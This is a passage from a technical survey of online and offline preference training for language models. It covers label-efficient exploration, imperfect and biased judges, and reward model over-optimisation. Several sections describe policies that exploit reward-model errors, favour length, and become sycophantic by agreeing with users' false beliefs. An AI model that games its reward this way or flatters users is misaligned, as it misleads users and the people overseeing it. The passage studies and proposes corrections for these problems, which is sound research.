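| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
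|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

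The gap between offline and online DPO is 5 points on MATH500 and more than 20 on AlpacaEval 2. How often the sampler is refreshed matters much less, as long as it is refreshed at all. The clearest exception is the Arena-Hard score from GPT-4o, which is 7 points lower for s = 10 than for s = 1.

The open-ended comparison probably overstates the value of fresh responses. It used only 1,000 prompts, so a run of 1,500 updates passed through them about 47 times. Online training used a new labelled pair for each prompt on every pass. If offline training had one pair per prompt, as is usual, it reused the same 1,000 pairs. The semi-online runs also generated new pairs on every pass, so the runs with s = 10 and s = 1 used the same number of labels and differed only in how fresh the responses were. The difference between them is small on three of the four conversation scores.

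The mathematics result is less open to this objection, because there were about 257,000 training problems. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer to a problem with every incorrect one, which gives many more labelled pairs from the same responses, but this made no substantial difference.

Some staleness was harmless in other experiments too. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their online data slightly, performance stayed the same, and it fell sharply only with more shuffling. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well with eight updates on the same responses as with one, probably because its updates leave out responses that have become too unlikely. Imitating the best of several responses worked better with two updates than with one, but many more updates hurt performance.

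In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, online training made the policy's choice of next token much more predictable, so its responses varied less and the judge had less to compare. Adding a reward for varied output did not reliably prevent this.

### Choosing pairs for a fixed model

The experiments so far compare older and newer responses. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and changed only which of its responses they sent to the judge. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and an exploration rule picked two. They trained a small reward model on the labels after every batch of 32. At test time, the system generated another 100 responses and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

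A reward model, rather than people, provided the preference labels. It was built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It gave each response a score, and the label for each pair was a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model. These simulated labels were so noisy that two draws for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time.

Passive sampling picked two responses at random, while Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high fitted rewards. Two further rules used an ensemble of ten small reward networks, whose disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty:

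- Infomax picked the two responses for which the networks' predicted win probabilities varied most.
- Double Thompson sampling chose one network at random and took the response it scored highest, then did the same with another random choice, repeating the second step if the responses were identical.

Double Thompson sampling performed best, averaged over five seeds. It matched the performance reached with 30,000 passively collected labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax learned quickly early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that were uncertain but clearly poor. Every method used the same fixed model and judge, so the reduction in labels came entirely from the choice of pairs.

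### Updating after every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with a policy that learns during collection. The study, from Google DeepMind, used a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on topics from writing to science. The judge was again simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The reward model drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator measured the win rate against π0 on 1,000 other prompts.

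The study compared four methods, all with one label per prompt:

- Offline training took every labelled response from π0, fitted a reward model and then trained the policy.
- Periodic training generated new responses after every 25,600 labels, refitting the reward model and the policy from their starting points each time.
- Online training updated both models after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration did the same but also chose the pairs to label.

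In each online round, the current policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two of the 16, chosen at random. The reward model takes a gradient step on the new labels without refitting to the old ones. The policy then trains on the labelled pairs. It also trains on the responses with the highest and lowest fitted rewards for each prompt, both for these 64 prompts and for another 64 that need no labels. A round generates 32 responses for each label, which makes sense when labels cost much more than computation.

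For a response a and its alternative b, the policy's parameters move in the direction

(p̂ − 1/2) · ∇ log π_θ(a|x),

where p̂ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a wins. A KL penalty holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights, so the anchor follows the policy slowly instead of staying at π0.

#### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevent this by adding a small positive number ε, called an "affirmative nudge", to the signal, which becomes p̂ − 1/2 + ε.

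Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p̂ is 0.7, the two responses have signals of 0.2 and −0.2, so the method pushes one up as strongly as it pushes the other down. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals become 0.25 and −0.15. The update still favors the preferred response, but it now tends to make sampled text more likely overall.

The paper justifies the nudge by experiment rather than deriving it. If responses were drawn exactly from the policy, adding a constant to every signal would not change the average update, just as subtracting a baseline does not. But the method samples each token from only the five most probable ones and trains partly on the best and worst of 16 responses, so the nudge raises, on average, the probability of the kind of text the policy already produces. That may stop probability from shifting to text that no comparison has covered, a problem similar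 to the collapse that Xiong and colleagues saw with DPO.

Without the nudge, a developer can stop training before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but both remedies gave lower win rates. The reward model mattered too. The best version that updated the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does, did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the full online method.

#### Measuring uncertainty

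An ordinary reward model gives one number for each response, with no estimate of its error. Asghari and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, which gives a set of plausible rewards for each response. It adds 100 pairs of small networks on top of the main reward model. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The reward from each pair depends on the sum of the two outputs.

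All 100 are trained on the same labels, so their predictions become similar for responses like those the judge has compared. For other responses, the predictions spread out because the fixed random parts differ. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%, and training them does not change the large shared network.

To choose a pair, the method computes the win probability under each of the 100 versions for all 120 pairs among the 16 responses. It sends the judge the pair whose probability varies most. If half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If they all give 0.99, the result is almost certain and the variance is zero. The variance is also zero if they all give 0.5, because every version then rates the two responses as equally good. The quantity p(1 − p), which measures the information in a label, is highest for that last pair, so it cannot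 by itself distinguish a known tie from a comparison on which the model has no information.

One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

This selection rule is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in a 2024 comparison. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison of the two in the new setting. Infomax may work better there because its candidates come from an improving policy, so fewer labels go to poor responses.

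### Ten times fewer labels

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, but not as well as information-directed exploration. All methods used the same judge and were compared by the number of labels they used, so the saving in labels can't come from a better judge or extra labels.

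This gain comes from more than fresher responses, because the online method also changes how the policy learns. It adds the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, whereas the offline method trains on random pairs. Comparing online training with information-directed exploration is a cleaner test of how much the choice of pairs matters. Information-directed exploration also changes the top of the reward model, but the same change did not help the other methods.

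Real annotators may behave differently from the simulator, which follows one fixed reward and fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Annotators disagree with each other, and their preferences may form cycles. Because the simulator both labels the training data and scores the results, the test can't detect whether the policy has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The prompts are also internal to Google, and the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the results.

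#### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper's most striking figure is a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, which is an extrapolation. No run used more than 200,000 training prompts. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

choosing a and b separately for each method. They then read off how many offline labels would match a million labels with information-directed exploration, and the answer was about a billion. That extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels it was fitted to.

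Small changes in the fit change the estimated gain a lot at that distance. Under this formula, the gain grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio between the two values of b. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the ratio is about 2.2. With the same gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate because π0 never produces the best responses, no number of offline labels will match the online result, and a ratio of label counts is no longer a useful measure.

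### Results that favour offline training

Online training does not always outperform offline training. In a cross-lingual tuning experiment, *CroCo* (2026) found that offline DPO gained roughly 0.6 over its baseline by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to the separate reward model, whose biases the online policy can learn to exploit. Offline training uses that model only to score a fixed set of responses. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model and found a large advantage for online DPO, so using one does not always cause the problem. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's new responses probably matters more.

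The expense of online collection can also be a reason to train offline. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks, where each new response is expensive. It generates several attempts at each task before training, pairs the best two with the worst two, and runs offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs.

### Fresher responses, more labels or a better judge?

The table separates the differences for the main comparisons. "Judge" means the source of the training labels.

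| Comparison | Same number of labels? | Same judge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: online or a fixed dataset | No | No, the online judge was weaker | Online ahead on all four datasets |
| Tang and colleagues: online or the same pairs shuffled | Yes | Yes | Online ahead, but close on general chat |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online or offline, open-ended prompts | Probably not | Yes | Online far ahead |
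| Lanchantin and colleagues: refresh every update or every tenth | Yes | Yes | Mostly small differences |
| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*: new rounds or repeated passes | No | Yes | Online ahead |
| Asghari and colleagues: online or offline | Yes | Yes | Online far ahead, with other changes to training |

The shuffling experiment gives the best evidence that freshness itself matters, and the refresh schedules suggest that responses a few updates old are fresh enough. More labels also help, but slowly. In the offline curve of Asghari and colleagues, ten times as many labels on responses from π0 helped no more than a better way of collecting them. The effect of a better judge is the least certain, because none of these comparisons changes only the judge.

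### One response from each policy

No language-model experiment reproduces the loop that Wu and colleagues analyse, which draws one response from the learned policy and one from π0, with a full refit after each label. Shi and colleagues ran the closest test of this sampling method, a three-round comparison in which it did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than drawing both responses from the learned policy. Feng and colleagues also changed the loss when they used this method in the PILAF experiments, and in the XPO experiment both responses came from the current policy.

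Tang and colleagues tested the pairing in offline training. One of their fixed datasets paired responses from π0 with responses from an online policy after 800 steps, and the golden model labelled the pairs. This dataset worked better than one that paired the 800-step policy with the 4,000-step one. Whether it also beat the original dataset, whose responses resemble those of π0, depended on the task. Tang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the fact that a policy that starts from π0 can learn more from responses it might have written itself. In an online loop, the learned policy supplies such responses anyway, so this result does not show that π0 should keep supplying one response in each pair after the two policies have diverged.

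## What happens when the judge is imperfect?

The convergence results assume that the labels follow the preferences the developer cares about. Suppose instead that the judge's choices obey the Bradley-Terry model with a reward r_J that differs from the true reward r. The proofs never use the fact that r is what the developer wants, so they hold equally well for r_J, and the learned policy approaches

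π_J(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(r_J(x,a)/β).

A more efficient loop reaches this policy, π_J, with fewer labels, whether or not π_J performs well on the true objective. The loop's gap to π* on that objective stops shrinking at J(π*) − J(π_J), and regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### A judge who rewards length

Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus b to the reward of every long response. The odds of a long response against a short one are then exp(b/β) times their value under π*. For b = 0.3, this factor is 1.35 at β = 1, 20 at β = 0.1 and 403 at β = 0.05.

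In the three-response example, A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If only B is long and the bonus is 0.7, the judge values B at 1.2 and slightly prefers it to C. The table shows the policy the loop converges to.

| β | Probability of B | Probability of C | Judged reward | True reward | True reward with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
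| 1 | 53% | 15% | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 16% | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 11% | 1.17 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 1.19 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

As β falls, the judged reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks near β = 0.25 and then drops. The true reward rises at first because B and C both replace A. (At β = 1 the bonus even helps a little, because it moves more probability away from A.) The true reward later drops because B also replaces C.

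At β = 0.5, the judge's bias barely lowers the true reward, but the policy reaches that reward by moving further from π0. The policy's objective is 0.270, compared with 0.384 for π* and 0.250 for π0, so the bias removes most of the possible gain over π0. Over 10,000 rounds, the bias adds about 1,140 to the regret, whereas the same loop with unbiased labels would have a total regret below 50.

A smaller bonus does less lasting harm here. With b = 0.3, the judge still ranks C first, and C's probability rises to 71% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.05. A small bonus does more harm on real prompts, because a good answer usually has longer versions of almost equal quality, and even a small bonus determines which one the judge ranks higher.

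### Random mistakes

Suppose the judge has the right preferences but gives the opposite label with probability ε, regardless of the pair. A response that should win with probability p then wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below 1/2, the better response still wins more often, so enough labels will identify it.

The noise makes each label less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the curvature of the loss by 1 − 2ε. When two responses are nearly equal and ε is known, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². Training needs about 2.8 times as many labels for ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many for ε = 0.4.

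An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ignores the flips, so it also underestimates the reward gaps. With ε = 0.2, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.57 and a true gap of 5 as 1.36. The policy then stays too close to π0, much as if β were larger. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so this corresponds to ε = 0.05.

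*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows the flip rate to vary from one comparison to another. If its model of the flips is right, minimising its loss on the flipped labels gives the same result as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones. But its guarantee for learning the flip rates assumes that the reward model or policy is already accurate. Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, because it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a judge often makes mistakes about long responses or likes them.

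### Bias that more labels do not remove

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse the sampling scheme at the centre of this subject, with one response from the learned policy and one from a fixed reference policy. In each of K rounds, M judges label the same pair. Each judge's win probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, but the absolute differences add up to at most ω over all rounds. The best achievable regret is then of order

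√(K/M) + ω, up to logarithms.

If every judge is off by 0.05 in each of 10,000 rounds, then ω = 500. Using 25 judges instead of one reduces the first term from 100 to 20 but leaves the second at 500. The matching lower bound means that no algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case.

Even this rate requires an algorithm that gives less weight to comparisons where the judge's imperfection could do the most damage. Simply pooling the labels can produce regret of order ω√K, which with one judge and ω = 10 is 1,000 instead of 110.

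Developers often try to detect bad labels by checking whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case their agreement is no evidence against it.

Reward models used as judges have biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models favoured structured responses in 89.5% of cases and verbose ones in 60.1%. On average, the features it studied correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases towards length, agreement with the user and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found biases related to the style of particular models and the order of the answers.

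In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO with each of two reward models. The first model's scores had an average correlation of 0.06 with response length, and the second's had a correlation of 0.19. Training with the second model produced responses that were 14% longer than with the first, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 20.7 instead of 31.3. The second model was also weaker at reasoning, so length bias probably explains only part of the difference.

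### When does training amplify a bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much training changes any trait of the responses. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If a fraction p of π0's responses have the trait, the best policy for a reward R changes that fraction by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over π0's responses with the trait, m₀ is the average over those without it, and Z is the average over all of them. In the length example at β = 0.5, this gives an increase of 41 percentage points, which takes B from 30% to 71%.

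Because of the factor p(1 − p), the bias has little effect on prompts where π0 almost always or almost never shows the trait. When β is small, the exponential averages depend heavily on the highest rewards. A few sycophantic responses with very high scores can therefore raise the rate of sycophancy, even if the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average.

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. As N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

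### Correcting a known bias

If a developer can detect the trait, subtracting a penalty from its reward can stop training from making it more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

The resulting policy shows the trait no more often than the reference policy π0, which sets the acceptable limit. Of all policies within that limit, it has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise produce.

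In the length example at β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.88 returns B to 30% and raises the objective from 0.270 to 0.377, close to the optimum of 0.384. The objective remains slightly below the optimum because B's true quality justifies an increase to 38%. The paper leaves testing the correction in training to later work. The correction's main practical weakness is the detector, because the model may learn sycophantic responses that the detector misses.

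Length bias is easier to detect. *RLHF Workflow* applied a penalty per character, which made responses much shorter but had mixed effects on benchmark scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that the bias need not be proportional to length, so a fixed penalty per character may be too strong for some responses and too weak for others.

Other methods change the judge. Fein and colleagues adjust the reward model's internal representations after training, using few labelled examples. This reduced the biases they targeted without making the rewards less accurate, but it only works for biases simple enough for a linear correction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instead adds training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature is the rejected one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure to other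 biases.

The KL penalty limits every bias, including unknown ones, because it limits how far the policy can move. This protection depends on keeping the anchor fixed. With β = 0.5, a length bonus of b = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a long response by 1.8. If the developer resets the anchor to the latest policy each round, the factor grows to 20 after five rounds.

Using π0 as a comparison point doesn't remove the bias toward length, since the judge adds the same bonus for length whichever policy wrote the response. It can even hide the bias, because once nearly all of the learned policy's responses are longer than those of π0, a win over π0 no longer shows whether the response won on content or length.

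### Errors that fresh labels can correct

Even with a perfect judge, the fitted reward model makes mistakes, and training exploits them. As training against a fixed reward model continues, the fitted reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as the usual pattern, called over-optimisation. The curve resembles the one for the length bonus, but here the judge would label the overrated responses correctly if it saw them.

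*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated rounds of labelling solve the problem. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, a new proxy learned from the labels, and PPO trained a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

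The study varied three parts of the procedure.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new proxy | Newest only; a sample from all rounds of the same size; all labels pooled | Pooling was best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward to optimise | Newest proxy; mean or minimum over all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; with larger ones, the mean and minimum came close to pooling |
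| Starting point of each policy | π0; the previous policy; a point between the previous policy and its own starting point | π0 was the most robust |

With pooled labels and a restart from π0, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, and the gold reward at a given KL divergence increased. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under every method of combining labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

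Pooling gave the last proxy four times as many labels as the first, and more labels alone reduce over-optimisation. But proxies that learned only from the newest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, so their advantage over the first proxy must come from having a trained policy's responses in their training data.

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Their responses had become too predictable for further training to change much. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs.

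Restarting from π0 seems to have mattered more than the KL penalty. With β = 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence of 200 is only 0.02 units of reward. The runs that started elsewhere also used their new starting point as the reference policy for the KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the starting point from that of changing the reference policy.

The gold model is correct by definition in this experiment. If it had favoured long responses, the shrinking gap between proxy and gold would have meant the policy was learning that preference more accurately. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) starts from biased preference data. It finds that similar rounds amplify the bias at first but largely suppress it by the fifth, when the win rate also improves more slowly.

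### Models that judge their own responses

A language model is a much cheaper judge than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the policy. A model that has learned a false claim is likely to write it and to rate it highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared models' self-ratings with reference judgements. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, rated their own responses too favourably, although QwQ's bias was slight.

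In a self-rewarding loop, the policy and the judge are the same model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses, scores them itself, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The improved model then writes and scores responses in the next round, in the hope that its scoring gets better along with its writing.

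*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a version in which the reward is the log-probability of the response under the current policy, which is also the anchor. An exact update then gives

π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x)^(1 + 1/β).

Each round makes common responses more common. This helps if the most common response is the best one. In the three-response example, the most common response is the worst, and with β = 1 its probability rises from 60% to 78% after one round and 94% after two.

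A fixed anchor can stop this process. If π0 stays the anchor, the policy after each round is proportional to π0 · π_t^(1/β). For β = 2, this converges to a policy proportional to π0², which gives A a probability of 78%, whereas resetting the anchor leads to 100%. For β of 1 or less, the fixed anchor only slows the process, and it doesn't improve the judgements for any β.

Small models may also be unable to tell their better responses from their worse ones. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rate its own responses, and about 80% received 4 points out of 5. Their alternative replaces ratings by asking the model for one excellent response and one of lower quality, then treating the first as preferred. This method reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 34.5%, but it relies on the model to make the first response better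 than the second.

Over several rounds, the preferred and rejected responses can become so similar that the DPO gradient almost vanishes. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds this similarity in the model's internal representations of the two responses, and avoids it by taking the responses from past and future versions of the model. Drawing one response from π0 would keep the responses different in much the same way.

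### Loss of variety

Optimising the KL-regularised objective doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Two responses with equal rewards have the same odds relative to each other under π* as under π0, and in the three-response example at β = 0.5, π* is more evenly spread than π0. But as β falls, π* concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards, and any bias in the judge affects which responses those are.

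Training can narrow the responses more than the objective requires. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small problem with three equally correct answers, using GRPO and an automatic checker instead of preferences. The answer that was most common at the start appeared in more samples, so it received larger updates and became more common still, until it had almost all the probability. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), online training is more prone to this collapse than offline training, because the training data become less varied as the policy does. Its method, DivPO, selects pairs for variety as well as quality, and it worked both online and offline.

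Models differ in how much variety they lose and when they lose it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose most of it during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model more varied than its target.

Standard checks can miss a collapse in text quality. *ECHO* (2026) studied preference training on 17 families of base models and found that a model's text can degenerate while the model still ranks held-out pairs accurately. Across runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's scores. The paper attributes the collapse to a shift in the network's last hidden state that is the same for preferred and rejected responses. A loss that compares the two responses barely changes under such a shift, even when it includes a fixed reference policy. Penalising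 the shift directly prevented collapse in runs up to three times as long as the standard ones.
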